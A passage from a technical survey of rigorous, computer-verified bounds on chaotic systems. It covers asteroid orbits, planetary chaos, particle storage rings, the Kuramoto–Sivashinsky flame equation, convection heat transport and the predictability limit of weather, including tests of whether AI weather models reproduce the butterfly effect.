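The width of the starting set made the problem difficult. The displacements can differ by up to 0.3 in either direction, so the spring's force can start anywhere between −0.9 and 0.9. Because b and the difference it multiplies are both unknown, the set bends strongly as it moves. A tool that approximates the motion with simpler equations must then allow for a large error at each step. CORA's participants split the set for this reason. Ariadne never finished because it would have needed too many pieces.

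CORA's participants placed two surfaces, called guards, across the flow. Trajectories reach a guard at different times, but the set of crossing points is thinner than the moving set because it has no extent along the direction of motion. Restarting from the crossing points therefore removes spread in this neutral direction, which the system itself would never remove. Tucker's plane in the Lorenz proof has the same effect. Without the guards, CORA's enclosure would have grown uncontrollably.

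DynIbex started from five smaller sets, each with one variable fixed at an extreme value, and halved any set it could not prove safe. Geretti and colleagues call this a partial worst-case analysis, so it is weaker evidence than an enclosure of the whole starting set. JuliaReach's result shows that a method whose sets can bend may have no difficulty, although its output needs an independent check because of the errors Qian and Platzer found.

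As in Tucker's proof, a computation over a short time can also settle questions about all later times. Berz and Makino divide the region of interest into cells, enclose the states reached from each cell after a fixed time, and draw an arrow from that cell to every cell the enclosure touches. If no arrow leads out of a group of cells, a trajectory that starts in the group will be back in it after every such interval. A ring of cells around the cycle could have this property. The cells have to be small because overestimation adds false arrows, and the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables.

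### An asteroid's orbit

Orbits in the solar system have almost no friction, so nothing shrinks old errors. The asteroid 1997 XF11 became notorious in March 1998 because early orbit solutions had it passing Earth on 26 October 2028 at less than a quarter of the Moon's distance (Chodas and Yeomans, 1998, *Could Asteroid 1997 XF11 Collide with Earth?*). Later predictions put the miss distance at 0.006 astronomical units (about 900,000 kilometres), more than twice the distance to the Moon.

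Martin Berz, Kyoko Makino and Jens Hoefkens used Taylor models to enclose this asteroid's orbit for ten years from January 1997, or nearly six revolutions. Their equations included the pull of the planets and relativistic corrections. The starting box allowed for errors of about 7.5 kilometres in each position coordinate and 1.5 centimetres per second in each velocity coordinate. The enclosure of the position stayed within about 0.001 AU, or 150,000 kilometres.

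Much of that width probably reflects a real spread in the asteroid's possible positions. A velocity error of 1.5 centimetres per second slightly changes how long each revolution takes, so the asteroid gets further ahead or behind every time round. By Kepler's laws, after ten years the positions should be spread over roughly 0.0001 AU when the asteroid is far from the Sun and moving slowly, and 0.0003 AU when it is close and moving fast. This variation also explains why the enclosure sometimes became narrower.

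AWA did far worse on a simpler problem with only the Sun and the asteroid. Neumaier reports that AWA could verify only about a year. Over that year, the Taylor-model program took more than 1,000 times as long as AWA, but its enclosure was about 10,000 times narrower. Shrinking the starting box to a width of 10⁻¹⁵ left AWA's final enclosure practically unchanged, so nearly all of that enclosure's width came from wrapping. After Makino tuned both programs, AWA verified about three revolutions, and the Taylor-model program took only about 60 times as long.

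Neumaier at first did not accept the ten-year result as a proof, because the published descriptions left out how the program combined its steps and controlled rounding. He later noted that lectures in 2002 supplied much of the missing information.

There are also gaps between the model and the real asteroid. The program used simplified formulas for the planets' orbits, less accurate than the best available data. The starting box came from observations, which give a confidence interval rather than a guaranteed bound. Position errors for near-Earth asteroids were typically between 10 and 1,000 kilometres at the time, so the box was optimistically small, although the method could handle boxes up to about 1,500 kilometres wide.

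The researchers computed the enclosure only part of the way to 2028 and extrapolated its growth from there. They expected it still to be narrower than 0.006 AU by then, which would be enough to rule out a collision. In a later talk, *Validated Integration of Asteroid Orbits*, Berz and Makino reported keeping the overestimation to a few percent over periods of up to 100 years.

Close encounters can end this gentle growth. Earth's gravity turns the path of a passing body through an angle of about 2GM/(bv²), where GM measures the strength of Earth's gravity, b is the miss distance and v is the relative speed. Two trajectories whose miss distances differ by a small amount d therefore leave in slightly different directions. After a further time t, this has moved them apart by about

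d · 2GMt/(b²v).

At a speed of 10 kilometres per second and a miss distance of 900,000 kilometres, the extra separation after a year is about three times the initial separation d. At a miss distance of 40,000 kilometres, it is about 1,600 times d, so an uncertainty of 100 kilometres grows to about 160,000 kilometres. The formula ignores the Sun's gravity, but it shows how strongly the separation depends on the miss distance.

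In 2029, the asteroid Apophis will pass within 40,000 kilometres of Earth's centre. In a validated integration of that encounter, the solver had to start splitting the set of possible states just before the closest approach. A single encounter multiplies the uncertainty once, but if an asteroid keeps returning, each encounter multiplies it again and the motion is chaotic.

### The planets

Planets avoid such encounters, and it is less clear whether errors in their computed orbits grow exponentially. Grazier, Newman and colleagues (2004) tested this for Jupiter, Saturn, Uranus and Neptune in *Long simulations of the Solar System*. For each of sixteen starting dates, they computed the orbits forwards for nearly 400 million years, then backwards for the same time, and measured how far the planets ended up from where they had started. Their method was so accurate that rounding caused nearly all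 of the error.

The four planets came back to within about 1.1 degrees of their starting positions. The energy error grew roughly like t^(1/2) and the position errors no faster than about t^(3/2), as expected from random rounding errors without chaos. The rounding errors partly cancel, as they did for Kehlet and Logg, which gives the square root, and the drift in position adds another power of t. Grazier and colleagues concluded that the outer solar system is not chaotic.

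A sound enclosure could not rely on this cancellation. It would have to allow for all the errors pointing the same way, so its error bounds would grow as t for the energy and t² for the position. After a million steps, the worst-case sum is 1,000 times the typical random one.

In 1989 Jacques Laskar found chaos in the inner planets' orbits and estimated that errors grow by a factor of e about every five million years. This period, 1/λ, is called the Lyapunov time. In 1992 Gerald Sussman and Jack Wisdom found a Lyapunov time of about four million years for the whole planetary system. They also found chaos in the four giant planets modelled on their own, although small changes to the model could make it disappear.

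The results for the inner planets are compatible with those of Grazier and colleagues, whose run with the inner planets covered only about 322,000 years and did not model Mercury as a separate body. With a Lyapunov time of five million years, errors would have grown by less than 7% over that run.

The disagreement about the outer planets is real. If the Lyapunov time had been five million years, rounding errors would have grown by a factor of about e⁸⁰ over 400 million years, and the planets would not have returned anywhere near their starting positions. So the sixteen trajectories were not chaotic at that rate, but ordinary error growth could have masked chaos with a Lyapunov time much above 20 million years.

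Wayne Hayes offered a convincing explanation in 2007. The positions of the outer planets were known only to within a few parts in ten million, and he found both chaotic and regular trajectories within that uncertainty, so both sides could have computed correctly from slightly different starting points. A sound enclosure would have to include the chaotic trajectories.

Planetary orbits have a long prediction horizon even when they are chaotic. With a Lyapunov time of five million years, an initial uncertainty of 15 metres (about 10⁻¹⁰ AU) in Earth's position would grow to 1 AU in about 115 million years, and each further digit of initial accuracy would add 11.5 million years. Errors in Earth's position grow by a factor of e in about five million revolutions, compared with about one and a half loops in the Lorenz system.

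These horizons are not certified, because they come from ordinary simulations and the horizon rule. Mathematicians have proved that some orbits in simplified planetary systems stay regular forever, but only if the planets are light enough. Neumaier notes that, for the Sun, Jupiter and the asteroid Ceres, the proofs available in 2002 worked only with unrealistic masses.

### Particles in a storage ring

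A conserved quantity can give a bound for all time even where positions drift. One of the competition problems is the Lotka–Volterra model of prey x and predators y, with x′ = 3x − 3xy and y′ = xy − y. Both populations rise and fall in a repeating cycle. KeYmaera X proved in 1.7 seconds that x·y³·e^(−x−3y) stays constant for any positive starting populations, so each trajectory stays on its own closed curve forever. The proof does not determine where on the curve the populations will be at a given time.

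Most real systems have only quantities that are almost conserved, but these can still give a bound that holds for a very long time. Physicists have applied this idea to storage rings, where magnets keep charged particles circulating inside a narrow pipe. Hoffstatter and Berz (1996), in *Rigorous Lower Bounds on the Survival Time in Particle Accelerators*, note that the Large Hadron Collider would have to keep particles circulating for about a day, or a billion turns. For the Tevatron at Fermilab, Makino and Berz (2017), in *Verified Computations Using Taylor Models and Their Applications*, give 20 billion turns in ten hours, but their figure of roughly 40,000 turns per second implies about 1.5 billion.

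Physicists usually simulate a sample of particles, which is not a proof. Enclosing the motion magnet by magnet for a billion turns would be hopeless, so Berz and Hoffstätter start from the one-turn map, a function M that takes a particle's position and direction at one point of the ring to their values one turn later.

If the magnets acted linearly, the particle's position and direction would trace an ellipse from turn to turn. In suitable coordinates the ellipse becomes a circle of constant radius r. Nonlinear magnetic fields distort the circle. In *Exact Bounds on the Long Term Stability of Weakly Nonlinear Systems*, Berz and Hoffstätter (1994) remove the distortions one order at a time by changing the coordinates again, until the particle moves on almost perfect circles.

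They cannot make the circles perfect. To remove a distortion, they have to divide by e^(iφ) − 1, where φ is a whole-number combination of the angles through which the particle's oscillations advance per turn. If φ is close to a multiple of 2π, the divisor is close to zero and the correction is very large. This happens near a resonance, where a magnet keeps pushing the particle in the same direction at regular intervals. The corrections then need not converge, so r still changes a little on every turn.

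Suppose r can grow by at most δ per turn anywhere inside the pipe. A particle that starts at a radius below r_min then needs at least

N = (r_max − r_min)/δ

turns to reach the radius r_max at which it might hit the wall. Nobody has to follow the particle for N turns. One only has to bound what can happen in a single turn.

Dividing the region into rings and using a separate δ for each improves the bound, because the changes are much smaller near the centre. If δ grew like the ninth power of r, for example, a particle starting at half the maximum radius would have a guaranteed lifetime up to 64 times as long.

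The difficult part is proving a small enough bound on δ, the largest value of r(M(z)) − r(z) over all particle states z. The two terms are almost equal, but plain interval arithmetic treats them as independent (the dependency problem) and so greatly overestimates their difference. Hoffstatter and Berz estimated that suppressing this overestimate by subdivision would take several million years of computing time. Because the low-order terms of the difference are known to cancel exactly, their program instead tracks each order separately and bounds only the terms that remain.

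Their main example is the PSR II, a ring that Los Alamos National Laboratory had proposed. Particles start at half the maximum radius, and the order is that of the approximately conserved quantity:

| Order | Guaranteed turns, plain intervals | Guaranteed turns, improved method | Estimate from sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 179 | 16,137 | 38,385 |
| 5 | 173 | 309,356 | 560,309 |
| 7 | 171 | 925,531 | 2,184,998 |
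| 8 | 171 | 1,004,387 | 2,248,621 |

A million turns means the radius grows by at most about half a millionth of r_max per turn on average. The last column uses the largest change found among many sample points, so it shows roughly how much the proof overestimates the change.

The guaranteed number of turns can be far below the number the particle actually survives, because the calculation assumes that every turn pushes the particle outwards as much as possible. For a frictionless pendulum swinging through 0.1 radians, the same method guarantees stability for about 432 billion time steps at order 7, although conservation of energy keeps the pendulum stable forever.

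For another starting region in the PSR II, Hoffstatter and Berz obtained a guarantee of 58.7 million turns, which fell to 45.8 million when they allowed for a small unknown error in the magnetic field strength. They acknowledge that these bounds are not strictly rigorous, because they treated the one-turn map as an exact polynomial. To estimate the effect of the missing terms, they added the difference between an 8th-order map and a 12th-order one as an error interval. This reduced the guarantees to 49.2 million and 39.6 million turns, so a proved bound on the missing terms would probably not change the result much.

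Later work replaced the uniform grid of intervals with a search that concentrates on the regions where the change in r might be largest. Weisskopf (2021), in *Application of Rigorous High-Order Methods and Normal Forms to Nonlinear Systems*, used such a search to calculate stability estimates for the ring of the Muon g−2 experiment at Fermilab. Muons decay so quickly that a few thousand turns are enough, and his simulations of particle losses covered 4,500 turns.

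## Flame and convection equations: many unstable directions at once

A flame front has a slope at every point along it, so its state consists of infinitely many numbers. Partial differential equations describe how such states change. Many of these equations are both chaotic and stiff, because long waves grow while short waves die away extremely fast.

The usual test case is the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation,

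u_t = −u_xx − u_xxxx + (u²)_x,

where the subscripts stand for derivatives with respect to time t and position x. According to *Half a century of the theory of synchronization* (2026), Yoshiki Kuramoto's version dates from 1976 and came from the study of oscillating media. Gregory Sivashinsky found the same equation independently a year later, for a weakly unstable flame front. In the flame, u is proportional to the slope of the front.

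### Long waves grow, short waves are stiff

For a very small ripple, the u² term is negligible. If the ripple has wavenumber k, meaning k waves in every 2π of length, the term −u_xx makes it grow at rate k² and the term −u_xxxx makes it decay at rate k⁴. The net growth rate is k² − k⁴:

| Wavenumber k | 0.5 | 0.7 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0 | −12 | −600 | −9,900 |

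Waves longer than 2π grow, and the fastest-growing one takes four time units to grow by a factor of e. A wave with k = 10 decays about 40,000 times as fast as that wave grows. The u² term transfers energy from the growing waves to short waves, which dissipate it, so the growing waves do not grow forever.

On a ring of length L, each wave must fit a whole number of times. Most authors rescale the ring to length 2π, which gives the wave that fits n times (mode n) the growth rate n² − νn⁴, with ν = (2π/L)², so a smaller ν means a longer ring. *Amortized Generative Modeling of Invariant Measures across A Family of Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDEs* (2026) describes how lowering ν takes the system from a steady state through travelling waves and periodic orbits to chaos, although regular behaviour returns over some ranges of ν.

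If u is an odd function of x, it is a sum of sine waves, −2a₁ sin x − 2a₂ sin 2x − …, and the equation becomes an infinite list of ordinary differential equations:

a_n′ = (n² − νn⁴)a_n − n(a₁a_{n−1} + a₂a_{n−2} + … + a_{n−1}a₁) + 2n(a₁a_{n+1} + a₂a_{n+2} + …)

At ν = 0.1212, modes 1 and 2 grow at rates of 0.88 and 2.06. Mode 3 decays at 0.82, mode 15 at about 5,900 and mode 100 at about 12 million.

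A simulation keeps the first few modes and drops the rest. An enclosure of that shortened system applies to the original equation only if it also bounds the effect of the dropped modes. But the solver cannot apply the usual test for a rough enclosure to all the modes, because the test limits the step to a small multiple of one over the fastest decay rate, as with the Robertson reaction, and here the decay rates have no upper limit.

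### One bound for infinitely many modes

*Rigorous Numerics for Partial Differential Equations* (Zgliczyński and Mischaikow, 2001) introduced the method of self-consistent bounds to get around this. The computer stores the first m modes explicitly and bounds all the others, called the tail, with a single formula such as |a_n| ≤ S/qⁿ, where q is greater than 1. It then needs to store only S and q for the tail.

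The tail bound works because damping grows like n⁴, while the u² term contributes at most something like n². Suppose that every mode satisfies the formula with q = 1.5. By an estimate of Wilczak and Zgliczyński, the products in the equation for a_n can then push it outwards at a speed of at most 3.6S²n²/qⁿ. At the edge of its allowed range, where |a_n| = S/qⁿ, the linear term pulls it back at a speed of (νn⁴ − n²)S/qⁿ. The pull is stronger whenever

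νn² − 1 > 3.6S.

For ν = 0.1212 and S = 1, this holds for every n ≥ 7, so one inequality covers infinitely many modes. A trajectory can leave the enclosure only if one of the first six modes outgrows its range. Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2025), in *Self-consistent bounds method for dissipative PDEs*, call this the isolation property and prove it for a whole class of equations, including the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow in a periodic box.

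Strong damping made the Robertson reaction slow to enclose, but it helps here. Once the tail points inwards, it stays bounded for as long as the leading modes stay in their ranges, so the fast decay of the high modes does not limit the step. The damping also removes old errors in the tail. With the numbers above and 15 stored modes, a step of 0.001 is enough to reduce S from 1 to about 0.12, the level at which the push from the other modes balances the damping.

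The leading modes still need an ordinary validated solver, and some of them are stiff too. In a proof described below, Wilczak and Zgliczyński stored 15 modes but applied the Taylor test for a rough enclosure to only 11, presumably handling the other four with the damping argument. They used a Taylor series of order 4. By the rule for a single decaying variable, testing 11 modes allows steps of about 0.0016, compared with 0.0004 for all 15.

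The enclosure must also be valid for the partial differential equation itself, not only for a finite number of modes. The same bounds hold for every truncated system that keeps at least the m stored modes. Wilczak and Zgliczyński prove that the solutions of these systems converge to a solution of the full equation as the number of modes increases, so the full solution also lies within the bounds.

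### What the proofs cover

*Rigorous Numerics for Dissipative Partial Differential Equations II* (Zgliczyński, 2004) uses self-consistent bounds to prove that the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation has a periodic orbit at ν = 0.127. *Pitchfork bifurcation and heteroclinic connections in the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky PDE* (Kubica and Zgliczyński) uses the same approach to follow a steady state over an explicit range of ν as two new ones branch off from it, and proves that trajectories run from the old state to the new ones.

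Other groups have proved the existence of periodic orbits without integrating forward in time. They write an approximate orbit as a sum of waves in space and time, then show that a true orbit lies close to it. No integration error builds up, so the method also works for unstable orbits. But it does not enclose the trajectories from a given starting set.

Wilczak and Zgliczyński (2020) prove chaos at ν = 0.1212 in *A geometric method for infinite-dimensional chaos*. They believe this was the first computer-assisted proof of chaos for a partial differential equation.

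The proof starts from two periodic solutions found by simulation. It uses 24 small sets, with one around each solution and eleven along each of two paths, one from the first solution to the second and one back. The flow stretches each set in a single direction. For 26 pairs of sets, the proof shows that the flow carries the first set across the second, so that its image extends beyond both ends of the second set in the stretching direction and stays inside it in all the others.

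Whenever sets are linked in this way, some trajectory passes through the entire chain. A chain can circle either periodic solution any number of times before crossing to the other. Therefore, for any infinite sequence of visits to the two solutions, such as 1, 1, 2, 1, 2, 2, ..., some true solution makes those visits in that order. Any sound enclosure starting from the set around the first solution must therefore eventually contain states near both, however good the solver.

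An earlier version of the paper, *Symbolic dynamics for Kuramoto-Sivashinsky PDE on the line* (2017), reports that each pair required enclosures of the whole set and of its two ends. With a few subdivisions, this came to 84 enclosures, computed on 84 processors. The slowest took 86 minutes.

As in Tucker's proof, short enclosures were enough, because each only had to last until the trajectories had crossed a chosen surface between two and six times. The stretching was also mild. Small separations grow by a factor of about 1.77 per return near the first periodic solution, and by about 2.57 over two returns near the second.

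The proof is weaker than Tucker's in that it does not show that typical solutions are chaotic. It also covers only odd functions. On a full ring, shifting any solution sideways gives another solution, so periodic orbits come in continuous families, and requiring u to be odd isolates them. The uncertainty in a real measurement of a flame front would include disturbances that are not odd, and these proofs do not bound their effects.

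Work in 2025 and 2026 has mostly produced simpler or more general integrators. *Recent advances about the rigorous integration of parabolic PDEs* (2025) encloses a solution at ν = 0.127 for one full period of an approximate periodic orbit, but does not prove that the solution returns exactly to its start. *A simple rigorous integrator for semilinear parabolic PDEs* (2026) validates a solution at the same ν over a time of 2.245/ν, or about 17.7. That solution seems to lie very near a stable periodic orbit, so the run did not involve chaotic growth. *Rigorous integration of semilinear parabolic PDEs* (October 2026) adds boundary value problems, which prescribe conditions at both ends of a trajectory.

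An integrator that encloses both a solution and its sensitivity to the starting state can prove that a periodic orbit attracts nearby solutions. *Rigorous C₁ integration of dissipative PDEs* does this for the Chafee–Infante equation, u_t = u_xx + λu − b(t)u³, where b(t) is negative during part of every cycle and the cubic term then drives u away from zero instead of towards it. The proof still shows that all solutions starting close enough to the orbit approach it exponentially, so a finite computation certifies their behaviour for all later times.

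The paper's other example, a forced Burgers equation, shows how much damping such a proof needs. Mode n decays at a rate of n^(2α), and the proofs succeed for 22 values of α from about 0.67 to 1. At α = 0.5, the damping no longer grows faster with n than the nonlinear term does. Below α = 0.5, even the unforced equation has solutions whose slope becomes infinite in finite time.

### Longer rings and ten unstable directions

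The chaos proof had to deal with only one stretching direction because a ring with ν = 0.1212 is short, about 18 in the original units. At a length of 32, five wavenumbers grow. Without the restriction to odd functions, each has a sine and a cosine version, so ten directions grow around the flat state. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* (2026) reports a simulation at this length that shows disorder in both space and time.

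Growing modes are counted around the flat state, whereas Lyapunov exponents measure average growth over the chaotic motion. There are usually fewer positive exponents than growing modes, so ten positive exponents would probably require a longer ring. Both numbers increase roughly in proportion to the ring's length. Distant parts of a long ring barely affect each other, so a ring of twice the length behaves much like two separate systems, each with its own set of exponents, and the largest exponent hardly changes.

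*Half a century of the theory of synchronization* explains that the long-run motion on a ring of finite length takes place on a finite-dimensional surface. It is therefore equivalent to the motion of a system of ordinary differential equations, though the number of equations grows with the length. *Structural Distinction in ODE and PDE Chaos* goes too far in calling this chaos intrinsically infinite-dimensional, since the simulation itself also used finitely many modes.

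The horizon rule still applies to a single enclosure, with λ as the largest exponent, so having many unstable directions does not in itself shorten the certifiable horizon. But if the set becomes too wide and the user splits it to go further, each unstable direction multiplies the number of pieces needed by about e^(λT).

Suppose the starting box is 0.01 wide in every direction and no piece of the final set may be wider than 0.1. One piece is enough until time 2.3/λ, when the fastest direction has stretched tenfold. The table shows roughly how many pieces are needed after that. In the last column, the ten exponents are λ, 0.9λ and so on down to 0.1λ, which is more realistic than ten equal ones.

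| Time | One unstable direction | Ten directions, all with exponent λ | Ten directions, exponents from λ to 0.1λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3/λ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4.6/λ | 10 | 10¹⁰ | 1,000 |
| 6.9/λ | 100 | 10²⁰ | 5 × 10⁷ |
| 9.2/λ | 1,000 | 10³⁰ | 6 × 10¹² |

If each piece took an hour of processor time, 10¹⁰ pieces would take more than a million processor-years. With unequal exponents, doubling the horizon to 4.6/λ looks feasible, but tripling it would take about 6,000 processor-years.

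These counts are for a program that splits only the directions that need it. Zhang and Yap's covering algorithm halves every coordinate, so a single split of a set with 15 stored modes would produce 32,768 parts. Each part also takes more computation on a longer ring, because a ring ten times as long needs about ten times as many stored modes. Walawska and Wilczak give an effective dimension of n² for an integrator that tracks sensitivities in n variables, even with an efficient algorithm, so 150 modes would give 22,500.

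A more precise measurement narrows the box in all ten directions at once, so it extends the horizon by as much as it would with one unstable direction, without adding pieces.

Chaos also becomes harder to prove. With one stretching direction, the program only has to check where the two ends of each set go. The theory allows any number of such directions, but with ten, a nine-dimensional surface replaces the two ends, and the program would have to cover it with small pieces.

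### Bounds on the heat that convection carries

Some bounds do not depend on how many directions are unstable. Mathematicians have proved that the solutions of the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation settle onto a bounded attractor, much as Lorenz trajectories settle into a ball. For Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a fluid layer is heated from below, they can also bound the average heat that passes through the layer.

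The Rayleigh number Ra measures how strongly the layer is heated. The Nusselt number Nu is the long-run average heat flow divided by the heat flow from conduction alone, so a fluid at rest has Nu = 1. In the two-dimensional layer that Lorenz simplified, convection can begin at Ra ≈ 658, and his parameter r is Ra divided by that value.

Lorenz kept only three modes of the fluid's motion and temperature. In his model Nu = 1 + 2⟨z⟩/r, so the bound ⟨z⟩ ≤ r − 1 gives

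Nu ≤ 3 − 2/r.

At r = 28 the bound on Nu is 2.93. Convection in Lorenz's model never carries more than three times as much heat as conduction, however strongly the model is heated, whereas in a real fluid Nu keeps rising. The bound is sharp for the three equations, but it is wrong for the fluid at strong heating because Lorenz dropped the other modes without bounding their effect.

Adding modes helps if one chooses them carefully. Olson, Goluskin and colleagues (2020), in *Heat transport bounds for a truncated model of Rayleigh–Bénard convection*, describe an earlier six-mode model in which some trajectories grow without bound. Adding two modes keeps the trajectories bounded and restores several balances that the full equations obey. For the eight-mode model, they computed sharp or nearly sharp bounds on Nu by searching for auxiliary functions of degree up to eight.

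When the heating was weak enough for the model to approximate the fluid closely, a steady flow carried the most heat. At stronger heating, a periodic flow sometimes carried more, but the model can be unrealistic there. For example, one of its steady states is hottest in the interior of the fluid, even though all the heat comes from below.

Olson and Doering (2022), in *Heat transport in a hierarchy of reduced-order convection models*, extended this to a series of larger models. They computed steady flows to find how much heat a model can carry and used auxiliary functions to prove that no trajectory carries more. Steady flows again carried the most heat when the heating was weak enough.

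Sum-of-squares problems grow too large for this approach to reach strongly turbulent flow. At degree eight, going from eight variables to 100 would enlarge the matrix from 495 rows to about 4.6 million.

For the full equations, mathematicians instead derive bounds with variational methods, which in effect use quadratic auxiliary functions. The best result that Olson, Goluskin and colleagues cite for a two-dimensional layer whose top and bottom exert no friction is

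Nu ≤ 0.106 Ra^(5/12)

for large Ra. It holds for every solution, turbulent or not, and for every starting state.

Nobody had found a solution of these equations whose Nu grows faster than Ra^(1/3). If Ra rises a thousandfold, a flow with Nu proportional to Ra^(1/3) carries ten times as much heat, while the bound allows almost 18 times as much. The ratio of the bound to the flow's Nu grows like Ra^(1/12). Either the bound is too loose or some undiscovered flow carries more heat than the known ones.

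Less is certain about real layers, which are three-dimensional and have friction at the walls. Olson and Doering report that experiments and simulations support heat flow growing as Ra^(1/3) from Ra ≈ 10¹⁰ to 10¹⁵. A competing theoretical argument predicts Ra^(1/2) at very strong heating. The 5/12 bound rules that out for two-dimensional layers without wall friction, but not for three-dimensional flow or for layers with friction. If the power changed to 1/2 beyond the range of the experiments, a further thousandfold rise in Ra would multiply the heat flow by about 32 instead of 10.

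## Weather: a horizon that better measurement may not extend

In the chaotic systems described so far, each extra digit of starting accuracy extends the horizon by the same amount, but in the atmosphere extra digits may soon stop extending it. In 1969 Edward Lorenz argued that a fluid with motions of many sizes can have a finite horizon, however small the starting error. According to *The real butterfly effect*, he meant this by "the butterfly effect", not the ordinary sensitivity of his three-variable system.

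### Errors that grow faster at smaller scales

A thundercloud can change completely within an hour, while a high-pressure system lasts for days. An error in a cloud's position therefore quickly ruins the forecast of that cloud, then disturbs somewhat larger motions, and eventually affects large weather systems.

Palmer, in *Quantum Reality, Complex Numbers and the Meteorological Butterfly Effect*, turns this into a short calculation. In three-dimensional turbulence, the kinetic energy at wavenumber k falls off as k^(−5/3). Eddies of size ℓ then have speeds proportional to ℓ^(1/3), so they turn over in a time proportional to ℓ/ℓ^(1/3) = ℓ^(2/3). Suppose an error needs one turnover time to spread to eddies twice as large. If the last step, to the largest size L, takes a time T, the step before it takes 2^(−2/3)·T, or 0.63T, and the one before that 0.40T. Even infinitely many steps take only

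T(1 + 0.63 + 0.40 + …) = T/(1 − 0.63) ≈ 2.7T.

The table compares this with a flow in which every step takes the same time, which happens if the energy falls off as k^(−3).

| Size of the eddies that contain the starting error | Horizon if the time shrinks as ℓ^(2/3) | Horizon if every step takes T |
|---|---|---|
| L/2 | T | T |
| L/32 | 2.43T | 5T |
| L/1,024 | 2.68T | 10T |
| L/1,048,576 | 2.70T | 20T |

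In the last column, the horizon grows with the logarithm of the accuracy, as it does with a single Lyapunov exponent. In the middle column, observing the air a thousand times more finely than L/1,024 lengthens the horizon by only 1%. The real atmosphere has a slope near −3 for large motions and near −5/3 below about 400 kilometres. Lorenz chose constants to resemble the real atmosphere and found a horizon of about an hour for cumulus clouds, a few days for ordinary weather systems and a few weeks for the largest motions.

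None of this has been proved for the atmosphere. According to *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows*, the main objection to Lorenz's model is that it combines an equation for two-dimensional flow with the −5/3 law. Palmer notes that the finite limit does not apply to two-dimensional equations. When he wrote, nobody had proved or disproved such a limit for the three-dimensional Navier–Stokes equations, which include friction.

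Friction smooths out eddies smaller than about a millimetre, so the halving has to stop there and the ordinary horizon rule applies again. If eddies 400 kilometres across turn over in a day, then by the ℓ^(2/3) law those a millimetre across turn over in about 0.16 seconds. A further tenfold improvement in accuracy would then extend the horizon by less than half a second, which would hardly help a forecaster.

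Errors in large motions may also spoil a forecast before errors in small ones do. Durran and Gingrich (2014) found that the starting errors in ensemble forecasts of two winter storms were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that such errors often limit regional forecasts.

### Estimates of the limit

Lorenz (1975) pointed out that theory shows predictability must decay, but not how fast. Most estimates of the rate come from running a forecast model from two or more similar starting states and measuring how quickly the runs separate, which Lorenz (1982) already described as common practice.

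*What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) tested how much smaller starting errors would extend forecasts. It used the operational model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which has more than 900 million grid points spaced about 9 kilometres apart. From each of six starting dates, three in winter and three in summer, the team ran ten 20-day forecasts with starting errors typical of current observations and another ten with errors a tenth as large. After 10–12 days, the forecasts in the first set differed from one another as much as randomly chosen weather states do. The second set took 14–15 days to reach that point.

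To see whether still smaller errors would help, they fitted the results with the equation

ε′ = (aε + b)(1 − ε),

where ε is the error as a fraction of its final level. If b is zero, small errors grow at the single exponential rate a, and the horizon has no limit. If b is positive, even a forecast with no starting error begins to go wrong at rate b, because disturbances keep arriving from small motions such as those in storm clouds. While ε is small, it grows from ε₀ to ε₁ in a time

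(1/a) ln[(aε₁ + b)/(aε₀ + b)],

which stays finite when ε₀ is zero. Once ε₀ is well below b/a, reducing it further gains almost nothing. Zhang and colleagues estimate that improvements beyond the tenfold one would add perhaps hours or even minutes.

That last estimate is less certain than the 14–15 days because it extrapolates a fitted curve, while the 14–15 days come directly from the runs. The figure from the runs relies on the model's errors growing like the atmosphere's. A second model with a 3-kilometre grid gave similar growth, but the group could run only one pair of 10-day simulations with it. *Reply to “Comments on ‘What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?’”* (2020) records that Žagar and Szunyogh questioned both the method and the experiments. Zhang and colleagues expect better models to resolve more small-scale instabilities, which would make their own estimate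 slightly optimistic.

The predictability limit is longer for larger motions. In the runs with small starting errors, motions under 200 kilometres lost all predictability within 3 days, those under 400 within 5 days and those under 1,000 within 10 days. Under the ℓ^(2/3) law, the ratios between successive times would be 1.6 and 1.8, and the rounded times give 1.7 and 2.

*Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning* (Vonich and Hakim, 2025) cites other physics-based experiments that gave somewhat longer limits, about 17 days for the middle latitudes and more than 20 for the tropics. It also traces the familiar two-week figure to a 1966 report in which errors in an early global model doubled every five days.

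These experiments also show a limit on what a sound enclosure of the same models could achieve. Apart from rounding errors, every run ends in a state that the model can reach, so an enclosure has to contain all of these end states. One of the ECMWF forecasts began on 24 December 2015, about two weeks before a severe cold spell in northern Europe. From starting states ten times closer together than current measurements allow, the model produced ten drastically different maps for the fifteenth day. One had slightly warm weather in northern Europe and extreme cold across most of the United States. No solver could enclose all ten forecasts in a set narrow enough to be useful.

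### Learned weather models

Since 2022, neural networks have rivaled or beaten the best physics-based forecasts. Most are trained on about 40 years of reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a forecast model. The network learns to advance the atmosphere's state by a fixed step, often 6 to 24 hours, and repeats the step for longer forecasts. If these networks had learned the atmosphere's full dynamics, they should have the same finite limit on how far ahead they can forecast.

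In *Can Artificial Intelligence‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig (2023) found that the AI model Pangu-Weather did not reproduce the effect. They tested six models in *Can AI‐Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* (2026). They ran five forecasts with each model from 26 June 2021, with starting errors a thousandth the size of those in today's forecasts, and compared the results with forecasts from ICON, a physics-based model.

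On a 2.5-kilometre grid, the variance between ICON's wind forecasts grew about 100,000-fold (nearly 17 doublings) in the first 12 hours, mostly where it was raining. Two days into the run, the variance was doubling only about once a day. Selz and Craig then used ICON at coarser resolutions for 45-day runs, with starting errors between 0.1% and 100% of today's, and measured how long each model took to reach a fixed level of uncertainty.

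| Model | Fast initial growth | Implied limit |
|---|---|---|
| ICON | yes | 12–13 days |
| Pangu-Weather, Aurora | no | none |
| FourCastNet and NeuralGCM on ordinary processors | no | none |
| GraphCast on graphics processors | from numerical noise | about 15 days |
| GraphCast on ordinary processors, NeuralGCM on graphics processors | from numerical noise | about 17 days |
| FourCastNet and GenCast on graphics processors | weak, from numerical noise | unclear |

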